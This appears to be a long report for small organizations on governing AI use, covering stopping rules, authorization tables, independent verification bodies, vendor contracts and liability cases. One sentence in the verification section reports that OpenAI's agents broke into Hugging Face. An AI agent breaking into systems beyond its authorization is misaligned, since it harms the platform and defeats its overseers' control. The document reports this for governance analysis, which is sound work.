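Someone has to be responsible for the AI decisions that take effect without individual review. In a survey of 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff, 38% said their organization had no clearly defined ownership of AI monitoring (Palmer, 2026, *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*). Cisco published the survey and sells monitoring software, so it benefits if readers worry about this. A small firm can fix the problem by naming one owner in writing for each use of AI, with a deputy for holidays. The owner needs the authority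 to turn the AI off without a meeting.

The owner also needs to write a stopping rule before launch, when nobody is tempted to explain away bad results. Suppose the retailer lets its AI send routine replies without review, and an employee checks a random 50 each week, which takes two and a half hours. If four or more are wrong, the shop stops the automatic replies. With a true error rate of 2%, this would happen in just under 2% of weeks, or about one false alarm a year. If the error rate has risen to 10%, the shop has a 75% chance of stopping in the first week and a 94% chance of stopping within two.

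Some events should stop the AI at once, such as a reply containing another customer's address. Software should enforce as many of these stops as it can, since an agent may be working at 3 a.m. After a stop, the AI can go back to writing drafts for people to approve until the owner has found the cause.

### An authorization table for a 40-person firm

The retailer could put its decisions on one page. The amounts below are illustrative, and in practice the page would name a person in place of each job title.

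| Work and owner | What the AI may do | Check | Limit | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing text (marketing manager) | Publish routine product descriptions; draft everything else | Software compares prices, sizes and materials with the catalog; a person reads 10 descriptions a week and every campaign or safety claim | 20 pages a day; the shop keeps the old versions | A false price or safety claim goes live |
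| Refunds (head of customer service) | Pay claims up to $50; recommend an answer on the rest | Software confirms the order, the payment, the return period and that nobody has refunded it; a person reads every refusal and 50 random payments a month | $50 per order and $500 a day | Four of the 50 are wrong, or claims double in a week |
| Supplier invoices (bookkeeper) | Match invoices to orders and prepare payments | Software looks for duplicates and wrong amounts; a person approves each payment and phones the supplier about new bank details | No permission to pay or to edit supplier records | A prepared payment uses bank details that nobody confirmed |
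| Hiring screens (general manager) | Do not deploy to score, rank or reject; the AI may schedule interviews | A person reads every application | Access to the interview calendar but not to applications | Any applicant gets a rejection that no person decided on |
| Contract advice (general manager) | Summarize contracts and list questions | A manager compares the summary with the contract; a lawyer advises if it is worth over $5,000 or the shop can't cancel within 30 days | No permission to accept, sign or send terms | A summary misstates a price, a deadline or a liability |

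Under the expected-loss rule, most marketing descriptions don't justify a review, because an awkward one does little harm. The software comparison and the daily limit guard against the AI repeating one false claim, such as that a lamp is safe to use in a bathroom, across hundreds of pages.

Invoices need more human attention because the sums are larger and fraudsters send convincing requests to change a supplier's bank details. Under the rule, a $5,000 payment justifies up to $70 of checking, which more than covers a phone call to the supplier on a number the shop already has. Calling is more useful than rereading the email because a forged request may look genuine.

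The shop will need to change the table once it has real figures. If three months of samples suggest that only 0.5% of refunds are wrong, the shop might raise the $50 limit. It should decide separately whether to raise the daily cap, since that depends on how much the shop can afford to lose before someone notices.

### When the answer is not to deploy

Refusing to use AI also has drawbacks, which the retailer should weigh. If it fills six jobs a year and gets 150 applications for each, reading them at four minutes apiece takes 60 hours, or $1,800. An AI screen might save $1,500 of that and might also let the retailer reply before good applicants accept other jobs. Human screening is also unreliable, because tired managers skim and have prejudices of their own.

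The shop should still refuse, even at a cost of about $1,500 a year, because it can't estimate the error rate without knowing how the people it rejected would have performed. The harm falls mostly on applicants, and a single bias could affect all 900 of them. Requiring a person's approval may not fix this, as the overseers in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment followed biased advice as often as fair advice.

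Some employers will decide differently. X0PA, a recruitment software company described in IMDA's framework, uses agents to score and rank applicants but keeps people in charge of shortlisting and final selection. It also trains recruiters to expect the agents to make mistakes about unusual careers. This is a reasonable safeguard for an employer with trained recruiters and enough hires to compare outcomes between groups. At the retailer, a busy manager who sees a ranked list of 150 applicants may never open the bottom hundred applications, in which case a low ranking has the same effect as a rejection.

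For contracts, what the shop loses by refusing to use AI depends on what it would do instead. If a lawyer charges $600 to read a contract and the shop signs ten large ones a year, requiring a lawyer costs $6,000 a year, which is cheap compared with an unnoticed five-year commitment. But the shop wouldn't hire a lawyer to read the terms of a $400 software subscription. A manager would skim them or sign without reading, so an imperfect AI summary may well be an improvement. Banning all AI use could also lead employees to paste contracts into their personal AI accounts, where the shop can't log or limit what they do.

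The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest that organizations consider reducing or eliminating low-value processes, which may be less risky than giving them to an agent. The retailer could use a fixed rule instead of AI to refund every claim under $15, once per customer per year. If it gets 40 such claims a month averaging $10, and 5% are false, it loses $20 a month to false claims, while having a person review all 40 would cost $80.

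An organization that decides not to deploy should set a date to reconsider, because models are improving quickly. The shop could retest contract summaries every six months on old contracts its lawyer has already read. A better model would help less with hiring, because the shop still couldn't measure the model's error rate.

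## What verification can a small organization get from outside?

A small organization can learn a lot about its AI model and vendor from outsiders, often for free. It will rarely find an outsider who can judge whether the AI does the organization's work properly, because that person would need the organization's cases, rules and definition of an error. Independent verification organizations (IVOs), outside expert bodies that assess whether an AI system meets stated criteria, may eventually help. For now, a small organization may gain more from a contract that gives it the logs and test access it needs to do its own checking.

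### What developers and vendors publish

When developers release a major model, they usually publish a document, often called a system card, that describes the tests they ran on it. The retailer can read it for free and learn, for example, how easily hidden instructions mislead the model. But the developer chose the tests, and none of them involved the retailer's returns policy.

The vendor of a refund product may also advertise its own results. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) advises small and medium firms to consider how a vendor tested its system and what documentation it provides, then test the vendor's claims themselves. The shop should ask how many cases the vendor used, where they came from, which version it tested and what it counted as an error. If a vendor claims 98% accuracy on 50 cases, it found one error, and the 95% Wilson range for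 the true error rate is 0.4% to 10.5%.

### Free tools and public programs

The UK's AI Security Institute offers Inspect, a free program for testing language models, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation offers a similar free one called Moonshot. An accounting practice with a programmer could use either to run its 100 old cases through two models. Without a programmer, it can compare the models' answers in a spreadsheet. Either way, the practice has to supply the correct answers itself, which took 20 hours and $1,200 to prepare.

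Government institutes mostly test frontier models, looking for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. Some regulators also run sandboxes, in which a firm tries out a system under official supervision. The European Union's AI Act requires member states to provide them and generally lets small firms use them for free. A start-up that sells hiring software could get useful guidance there on the rules it must meet, but a shop that buys the software would gain less, because it still would not know how many good applicants the software rejects. A 2025 pilot in Singapore came closer to what adopters need by pairing companies that used generative AI with specialist testers, but such a program can only help the few firms it accepts.

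### Standards, certificates and insurance

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency published in 2023, is free and voluntary. It divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the retailer, that means naming an owner for each use of AI, writing down whom the use affects, testing it and acting on the results. NIST doesn't certify anyone against the framework. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for how an organization manages AI, and a certification body can audit an organization against them.

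CSET warns that most guidance of this kind assumes abundant resources, and that even its own comprehensive version is probably too burdensome for small firms. It suggests starting with a narrow use, limiting what the AI can access and making an existing leader responsible. The retailer could spend an afternoon comparing its one-page authorization table with the NIST framework, then fix only the serious gaps.

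Certification costs more. Certification bodies usually quote a price for each client, so the figures here are invented. If an audit takes six days at $1,500 a day and 80 hours of staff time at $60 an hour, it costs $13,800, more than the accounting practice spends on six months of checking. The practice would get evidence that it has sensible procedures and follows them. For example, an auditor can confirm that the practice samples 150 transactions a month without knowing whether the AI codes them correctly. The certificate may still be worth buying if large clients insist on one.

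A vendor's certificate has the same limits, and buyers can easily read too much into it. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software that interprets DNA evidence, warns of "audit washing", in which a poor audit lends credibility to an inadequate system. ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* notes that managers can point to a completed audit as proof of due diligence, which makes it harder to raise further questions. The retailer should ask what the audit covered before giving the certificate any weight.

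Insurance pays for some losses but doesn't make the work more accurate. Some insurers now sell cover for AI errors, while others exclude AI from ordinary policies, so the shop should first ask its broker what its existing policy covers. A policy with a $5,000 deductible wouldn't pay for a wrong $50 refund, but it might pay if the agent sent out the whole customer list. The insurer's application form can also be useful, because its questions show which controls the insurer cares about.

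### Pooling test cases or hiring an expert

Organizations that do similar work can share test cases. Suppose 40 accounting practices contribute 25 old transactions each. If two accountants each spend six minutes on every one of the 1,000 cases, the work takes 200 hours. At $60 an hour, that costs $12,000, or $300 per practice.

| | 100 cases, one practice | 1,000 cases, 40 practices |
|---|---|---|
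| Cost to each practice | $1,200 | $300 |
| 95% range if the AI gets 4% wrong | 1.6% to 9.8% | 3.0% to 5.4% |

The narrower range describes the average practice in the group. A practice whose clients are all restaurants may have a different error rate, so it should still test some of its own cases. The group also has to remove clients' details and keep the answers away from vendors, who might train on them. Hospitals in multi-hospital systems test their predictive AI much more often than independent hospitals do, which is some indirect support for sharing.

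A small firm can't run its own review board, but CSET suggests that outside partners can provide some independent review. The firm will get the most from them if it sets a narrow task. For example, an accountant from another practice could spend five hours judging 50 high-stakes transactions from the original documents, without seeing the AI's answers. This would cost $500 at $100 an hour. A general "AI readiness" review could easily cost more without checking any transactions.

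### How an IVO would assess a product

Kalkar and colleagues propose a more formal process for higher-risk uses. Lawmakers would first set criteria for which uses need an independent assessment, including how severe and reversible the harm is, how much the system does on its own, and whether people can contest its decisions. If a hypothetical vendor sold 200 small employers software that ranks job applicants, that software would probably need an assessment, while the retailer's refunds probably wouldn't.

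Before testing, the IVO would write a plan that sets out the question, the version, the use, the people affected, the methods and the evidence it needs. That evidence would be both upstream, such as how the developer built and tested the model, and downstream, such as logs, complaints and how managers use the rankings. If a company refused to hand over evidence, an arbitration authority would decide whether it had to.

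The IVO would then report what passed, what failed and what it couldn't assess. It could find "insufficient evidence", so a company couldn't pass by withholding records. The vendor could fix a problem and have the IVO retest it. Employers would receive the findings relevant to their use, without the developer's trade secrets, and the public would get a short statement of the result and its limits. Employers, regulators, courts and insurers would use the findings as evidence in making their own decisions.

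Much of this system doesn't exist yet. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody accredits or certifies AI evaluators, that the pool of qualified ones is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier labs, and that no reliable test exists for some questions. An IVO that met every procedural requirement could still use a method that doesn't measure what an employer needs to know.

Prices are also hard to find. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article posted by Senator Jerry McNerney's office, the investigation used about $400,000 in AI model credits, which OpenAI supplied free. The model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. An assessment of hiring software would be far smaller, but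 $400,000 would pay for more than 55 years of the retailer's $2 refund reviews at 300 a month.

### One version in one use

A finding can stop being true when the work changes, even if the AI stays the same. Suppose a refund agent gets 1% of text-only claims wrong and 8% of claims with photographs. At a clothing shop where 10% of claims include a photograph, its error rate is (0.9 × 1%) + (0.1 × 8%) = 1.7%. At the lamp shop, where 60% do, it is (0.4 × 1%) + (0.6 × 8%) = 5.2%. An IVO could accurately report 1.7% for the clothing shop, but relying on that figure would badly mislead the lamp shop.

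Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to the version and use that the evaluators examined. The same software can expose applicants to different risks depending on how a manager uses it. A manager who reads every application may notice a strange ranking that one who interviews only the top ten will miss. Their verification record would name excluded uses and the people with the authority to decide. It should also list anything the IVO didn't examine.

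Strict limits make verification expensive. Kalkar and colleagues cite a tracker showing that leading labs release a model about every two months. A vendor that adopted each one and bought a new $60,000 assessment each time would spend $360,000 a year. It could save money by keeping the verified version longer, or by asking the IVO which results a change is likely to affect. A new model needs new accuracy tests, but the IVO may not need to recheck who can read the applicants' files.

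### What the new laws require

Kalkar and colleagues list five state laws from 2026 on independent verification organizations or AI auditors. Only the Illinois law requires AI companies to undergo regular audits, and it covers only large frontier developers.

| Law | Main requirement | Use to a small adopter |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | A state agency must write criteria for designating IVOs by January 1, 2028 | It could choose an evaluator that the state has vetted |
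| California AB 1405 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 | It could look up an auditor |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | The state must run a voluntary pilot with up to five IVOs | It could look for products that an IVO has verified |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers need an annual independent audit from 2028 | Indirect, because the audits cover catastrophic risks |
| Virginia HB 797 | A state commission studies whether IVOs would be useful | None yet |

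Under the California law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or use AI, and a designation isn't a state endorsement of any AI system. An IVO may take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and funding, but the law doesn't require it to publish its findings about any product. The retailer might therefore learn that a vendor's evaluator is competent but not whether the vendor's product works well.

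Connecticut's governor signed HB 5222 on June 2, according to Covington's *Connecticut Extends AI Regulation to Subscriptions* (2026). The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) gives the pilot's dates as October 2027 to March 2031. IVOs must have procedures for reassessing a verified model after a material change to its training data, deployment context or intended use, much as Kalkar and colleagues recommend.

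The pilot gives IVOs more influence over the standard than supporters' descriptions suggest. In a press release from Fathom, a group that promotes IVOs, Johns Hopkins professor Gillian Hadfield says that government sets the safety outcomes and licensed experts verify them. Under the bill, each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, measurements and targets, and the state decides whether to approve the applicant. Five IVOs could therefore verify products against five different standards, and an adopter would have to read the standard as well as check which IVO issued the certificate.

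### Whether to start with the labs

Kalkar and colleagues argue that this system is taking shape around frontier labs and catastrophic risks. They point to a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress, under which the government would act only on imminent risks such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Refund agents and hiring tools fall far below those thresholds. In their view, lawmakers have confused whom to evaluate with whose decisions the evidence should support. Evaluators could become very good at answering developers' questions and still give an employer no evidence on whether to use a ranking tool.

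The five laws support only part of this argument. California's covers AI systems in operation as well as models, and Connecticut's takes account of how an organization uses a model. But only Illinois's law guarantees evaluators paying customers, and those customers are frontier labs. Two federal proposals, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act and the FRONTIER AI Act, would also focus on frontier models and catastrophic risk. Evaluators are likely to develop the skills these clients need. Kalkar and colleagues could themselves benefit from a wider market, since they work for organizations that evaluate AI or promote its evaluation.

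There is a good case for putting frontier risk first. A shop can survive a bad refund and learn from it, but society can't rely on learning that way from an AI-enabled biological attack. CIO Dive reports that McNerney, who wrote SB 813, defended it by citing the risks AI could pose to humanity. One dangerous model can also reach thousands of adopters, who can check their own refunds but can't inspect how the developer built the model. Because qualified evaluators are so scarce, a state that required assessments of every hiring tool might get many shallow ones and delay assessments of the labs.

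Kalkar and colleagues reply that early choices about methods, access and training will be hard to change later. That is a reason to include adopters in the rules now, even if the labs face the first compulsory audits. The most useful step would be to make developers share information about their underlying models with anyone qualified to evaluate a deployed product, which would require far fewer evaluators than auditing every adopter. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to give information to companies that build the models into their own products.

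### Michigan's auditors and the missing data

In 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, an automated system for detecting fraud by benefit claimants. Gilman writes in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology that over two years it accused more than 40,000 people with no human involvement. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that about 3,000 falsely accused people won a $20 million settlement.

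The agency also had trouble getting information out of the system. Kalkar and colleagues, drawing on research by Escher, Banovic and Green, report that it relied on developers at its vendor, FAST Enterprises, to answer data requests. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency failed to provide credible, complete and timely data, which hampered later audits.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency acknowledged some of this in its replies to the auditors in *Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023). It said it was slow to make changes because of "vendor dependence" and an aging system, and it described some technical failures as outside its staff's oversight. In spring 2020, a developer's error let the system make first payments before its fraud screening had run, and the error lasted more than six weeks. The agency had reason to blame its technology, since it was facing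 criticism from the auditors and, at the peak of the pandemic, was receiving 77 times its usual number of weekly claims. Even so, an organization has to be able to see a failure in order to correct it, no matter who caused it.

A 2020 Deloitte report was the first to document many of the agency's shortcomings. The agency has since hired Deloitte to build a replacement system that should give staff easier access to data. The agency's replies give no sign that Deloitte slanted its findings, but a reviewer that might be hired to fix a system has a reason to find that it needs replacing. Kalkar and colleagues would bar IVOs from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate.

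MiDAS predates today's language models, but organizations that adopt newer products can end up in the same position. Michigan now uses an AI case reader that runs on Google's Vertex AI platform to help process food-aid applications, according to Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). At the retailer, the agent might refuse a refund in March and the customer might dispute that decision in June. If the vendor deletes its logs after 30 days, nobody can find out which photograph or policy the agent used.

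### Contract terms that secure the evidence

An organization should negotiate access to evidence before it signs a contract, while the vendor still wants the sale. Tech Policy Press' *AI Audits Need a Power Test Not Just a Fairness Score* recommends that public bodies' contracts guarantee access to documentation, change logs and incident reports. A private firm needs much the same access. The periods below are illustrative.

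| Term | What to ask for | Why the retailer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Every input, record consulted, output and action, kept for 12 months in a format the shop can export | To reconstruct a disputed refund and draw random samples |
| Version notices | 30 days' warning before a change of model, instructions or tools, with the old version available until then | To replay 200 old requests, which takes about 10 hours |
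| Test access | A copy of the product with payments and emails disconnected, and permission to try hostile messages | To find failures without paying or writing to anyone |
| Incident reports | Notice within three days of a serious failure at any customer using the same product | To stop the agent before the failure reaches the shop |
| Outside review | The right to show logs and documents, in confidence, to an auditor or insurer | To get a second opinion without asking the vendor's permission |
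| Exit | A full export of the shop's data when the contract ends | To compare a new vendor's product on the same cases |

The log clause has to be specific, because a vendor can satisfy a vague one with a list of payments. Good records allow an audit like the one in *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which used five years of real decisions to compare outcomes from a public employment agency's AI system across groups, over time and at each stage of recruitment. Independent evaluations of AI systems in public use are still rare, according to the paper.

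Buyers shouldn't assume that such records exist by default. *Auditable Agents* (2026) argues that publicly available agent software is poorly equipped for auditing. Part of its evidence is an automated scan of six public projects, which produced 617 security findings, 44% of them critical. This evidence is indirect, because a security weakness isn't the same as a missing log, but the paper argues that an auditor can't trust the records of an agent whose inputs nobody has validated. The retailer can check whether the records exist by asking the vendor, before signing, to export the complete record of one refund.

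A large vendor may refuse to change its contract for a shop with 40 employees. The shop can then compare vendors' standard terms and, if a product doesn't provide logs, choose another or use the AI only for drafts. It can also save its own copy of each request and reply and check them against its payment records. Those copies won't show what the agent read, but the shop can check a sample of the results.

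Customers of the same vendor can also bargain together. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (The Markup, 2023) reports that, according to FAST Enterprises, six other states use its unemployment software. The company would find it harder to refuse seven states asking for the same data access than one. A trade association could help small firms do the same by drafting one set of terms for its members.

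### Who should pay for shared verification

A vendor that hires its own evaluator can choose a lenient one. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get a top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another. SB 813 bars payments that depend on the result, but an evaluator may still be lenient to get hired again. Kalkar and colleagues examine several other ways to fund evaluations.

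| Existing model | Who pays | Main weakness for AI verification |
|---|---|---|
| US board that oversees company auditors | Public companies and broker-dealers, through compulsory fees | It would take a new law |
| UK financial regulator's expert reviews | The firm under review | A review happens only when the regulator orders one |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million | The board depends on Meta to add money |
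| International Accord on garment workers' safety | Clothing brands, on a sliding scale | Brands can decline to join |
| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US government and the motor industry | Funders have to be kept away from the reviewers |

Kalkar and colleagues favor compulsory fees, which companies would pay into a fund. A separate administrator would choose the IVO and pay it for completing agreed stages of work. Frontier labs would pay first, and adopters would contribute as the system grew to include them. The comparison with the US audit board is imperfect because its fees pay for oversight of auditors, while public companies still hire and pay the auditors themselves. The proposed fund would take that choice away from the company. Because one administrator would have a great deal of power over which evaluators get work, Kalkar and colleagues want published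 rules, fixed terms for the people who assign the work and an annual audit of the fund.

Small adopters can't wait for such a law, but they could try a voluntary version. If the 200 employers that use the hiring software split a $60,000 assessment equally, each would pay $300. If only 80 joined, each would pay $750, and the other 120 might learn the result without paying. The vendor could solve that problem by paying the $60,000 and adding $300 to each subscription, as long as the employers' trade association, not the vendor, chose the evaluator and received the full report.

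## Who is answerable when an organization could not check the work?

An organization that lets AI-generated work take effect usually has to answer for the result, even if it had no practical way to check the work. It may recover some of the cost from its vendor, but standard software contracts usually limit that to a small sum. Lawmakers make allowances for small organizations, mainly on paperwork and fines, but they have rarely reduced what a firm owes the person it harmed.

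### An airline and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt looked for flights on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets and applied for the reduction on November 17. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides couldn't agree on a refund.

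The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. According to Rivers's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, made an untrue or misleading statement, and was negligent, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Rivers took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" and called the argument remarkable. Rivers found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Rivers also found that customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another.

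The airline had to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages. The decision also contains an arithmetic error that a mechanical check would have caught. The two tickets it lists add up to C$1,640.36, as Moffatt had calculated, but Rivers mistakenly changed the total to C$1,630.36. As a result, Moffatt received C$10 too little.

The Moffatt decision doesn't bind any court. In a message to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) calls it "a low-level decision" that analyzes the problem only superficially. Sookman (2024) sees it as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. Air Canada also argued its case poorly. It gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and it relied on contract terms without producing them.

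Because the claim depends on negligence, a retailer that could show it had tested its chatbot on 200 common questions and corrected the mistakes could argue that it had taken reasonable care. A retailer with no record of any checking would find that much harder.

### Invented citations

Courts have dealt far more often with people who file documents citing cases that an AI made up. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or implied, that someone had relied on such material. It grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Vaquill (2026) reports that it listed 2,184 cases by October 10, 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

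The database can't show how often AI invents citations, because nobody knows how many filings went unquestioned. Some of the growth may come from judges and opposing lawyers checking more carefully. Most of the US cases involved people without a lawyer, according to a 2025 analysis by Riana Pfefferkorn that Willison quotes.

Courts have punished lawyers for faulty AI-written filings despite their explanations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a lawyer turned to ChatGPT when his firm's research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases. A colleague signed the filing without reading the cases it cited. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the invented cases after the court questioned them. In 2024 a federal court in Texas fined a lawyer $2,000 even though he said he had checked his AI-written filing with a second AI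 tool, which hadn't flagged the problems.

Trusting a colleague was no excuse either. In a 2025 case against Walmart in Wyoming, one lawyer used his firm's own AI tool to find precedents, and two others signed the motion without checking them. The judge fined the first lawyer $3,000 and each of the other two $1,000. Lack of money was also no excuse. A man who represented himself in a Missouri appeals court had hired a cheap online consultant to write his brief, and nearly all the cases in it were fictitious. In 2024 the court ordered him to pay $10,000 toward his opponent's costs.

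The US federal rule on signed filings requires an inquiry that is reasonable under the circumstances, which can include how much time the lawyer had. But confirming that a case exists takes a minute or two, so a deadline is a poor reason to skip it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one state's court rules that makes this check explicit. It also cites a 2025 article in which specialist legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, so a lawyer who buys one still has to look up the cases.

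These rulings are a weaker guide to work that is hard for anyone to check. A judge can easily say what a careful lawyer would have done about an invented case, but would find it much harder to say what a careful employer with 40 staff would have done about an AI ranking of 150 job applicants.

### Developer, vendor, adopter, employee

Suppose the retailer wrongly refuses the refund for the broken lamp. A developer trained the model, a vendor built the refund product, the retailer chose to use it and wrote the returns policy, and an employee approved the refusal. The customer bought the lamp from the retailer, so she would normally claim against the retailer. The retailer can then try to recover its loss from the vendor, and the vendor from the developer.

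The employee will seldom have to pay, because in most legal systems employers are liable for mistakes that employees make in the course of their work. Licensed professionals such as lawyers, doctors and accountants also answer personally to courts or regulators for what they sign. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. An employee with one minute to approve each refund is in that position. Her employer can discipline or fire her, but it will still owe the customer the money.

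Developers and vendors are more exposed to liability when the fault lies in the product itself. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant proceed with a discrimination suit against Workday, whose software screens applications for employers, on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent. The judge didn't decide whether the software discriminated.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, now law, requires courts to divide liability for AI-related discrimination between developer and adopter according to their relative fault. If a court awarded a rejected applicant $50,000 and put 70% of the fault on the employer, the employer would owe $35,000 and the developer $15,000. The developer isn't liable under this provision if the employer used the product in a way the developer hadn't intended, advertised or contracted for. An employer that ranks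 applicants with a tool sold for drafting emails may therefore have to bear the whole loss.

### What vendor contracts leave to the customer

A common clause caps a vendor's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a retailer pays $200 a month, the cap is $2,400. If the AI misreads the returns policy and wrongly pays out $50,000, the retailer can recover at most 4.8% of that from the vendor. It may recover nothing, because these contracts also tend to exclude indirect losses, disclaim any promise that the output is accurate, and make the customer responsible for checking it.

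The cap binds only the companies that agreed to it, so a customer whom the AI misled can still claim her full loss from the shop.

Vendors have good reasons to insist on a cap. A vendor with 5,000 such customers earns $12 million a year. If one faulty update cost each of them $50,000, their losses would total $250 million. Without a cap, the vendor would have to raise its prices or stop serving small shops. It also can't see whether a customer checks the work.

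A small buyer may negotiate a higher liability cap for particular failures, such as a data breach or an unannounced change of model, but a higher cap helps little if the buyer has no logs to prove what went wrong.

Colorado's new law voids contract terms that protect a developer or an adopter from liability for its own discriminatory acts in important AI-influenced decisions. It doesn't affect most other commercial terms, so an ordinary liability cap would still apply to a wrong refund. Holland & Knight (2026) advises companies to review their AI vendor contracts immediately.

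### What the law requires of adopters

Most of the new rules on important decisions about people have not yet taken effect.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties of an adopter | Allowance for small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Starts December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products | Competent human oversight, monitoring, logs, notice to people affected | Lower maximum fines |
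| Colorado SB 26-189 | Due to start January 1, 2027 | Notice, explanation of adverse decisions, human review on request, records | No size exemption; review only as far as "commercially reasonable" |
| California rules on automated decisions | Due to start January 1, 2027 | Notice, a way to opt out or appeal, explanation on request | Many small firms fall outside the rules |
| EU data protection law | In force since 2018 | Limits on solely automated decisions; human intervention on request | None for these decisions |

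The retailer's refunds fall outside the EU's high-risk categories and the areas the two states cover. A hiring screen would fall under the EU or Colorado rules if the retailer used it in either place.

**European Union.** The AI Act calls adopters "deployers". The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months and stop using the system if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

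These duties were to start in August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It also extended relief meant for small firms to more companies, including "small mid-caps", which Steptoe describes as having fewer than 750 employees and meeting a limit on turnover or assets. But the relief mostly helps companies that build AI, for example by simplifying the form for technical documents. The regulation did not amend Article 26, so a 40-person employer will owe applicants the same oversight as a multinational does.

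The maximum fine for breaching these duties depends on the company's size. For a large company, it is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a small one, it is the lower of the two, so a shop with a turnover of €5 million could be fined at most €150,000.

A small firm can also take on a developer's duties by accident. If it uses a general chatbot to rank applicants, it may have turned the chatbot into a high-risk system and become its legal "provider". The original provider would normally have to help with documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should change its product into a high-risk system.

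The AI Act's training duty already applies to every adopter, though the July regulation softened it. Firms must take steps to help their staff understand AI, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Colorado's new AI law replaced a stricter one that had never taken effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the legislature dropped the general duty of care and the annual impact assessments. The remaining duties apply when AI materially influences a decision in areas such as employment, housing, lending or health care.

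An employer must tell applicants that it uses such a system. It must describe the AI's role in plain language within 30 days of an adverse decision. The applicant can correct wrong data and ask for "meaningful human review", which means that a trained reviewer with authority to change the decision must consider the primary evidence and not default to the AI's output. The employer must keep records for three years. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, firms generally get 60 days to fix a violation where a fix is possible, unless they violated the law knowingly or repeatedly.

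In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a legal challenge by xAI might delay the law. The attorney general's detailed rules, still in draft in late October, could also change how it works in practice. On behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least 12 months to comply in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The attorney general had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", and that offer doesn't bind later enforcement. EPIC, a privacy group, joined consumer and children's advocates in urging stronger rules.

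California's rules start on the same day, but many automated systems fall outside them because the underlying privacy law covers only certain businesses (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The law covers a business if its annual revenue exceeds about $26.6 million (a figure due for an inflation adjustment in January), if it buys, sells or shares the personal data of at least 100,000 residents or households, or if it earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing such data. A 40-person company using the same hiring tool in both states could be covered in Colorado but exempt in California.

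The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A firm may make them only if they are necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorizes them, or the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

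Under EU regulators' guidance, a firm can't avoid the restriction by having someone approve every output without considering it. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that the restriction also applies to a company that calculates credit scores if lenders rely heavily on those scores. A vendor that ranks job applicants could be in a similar position if employers nearly always follow its ranking. The UK loosened its version of the restriction in a 2025 law, but people can still ask for a human to intervene.

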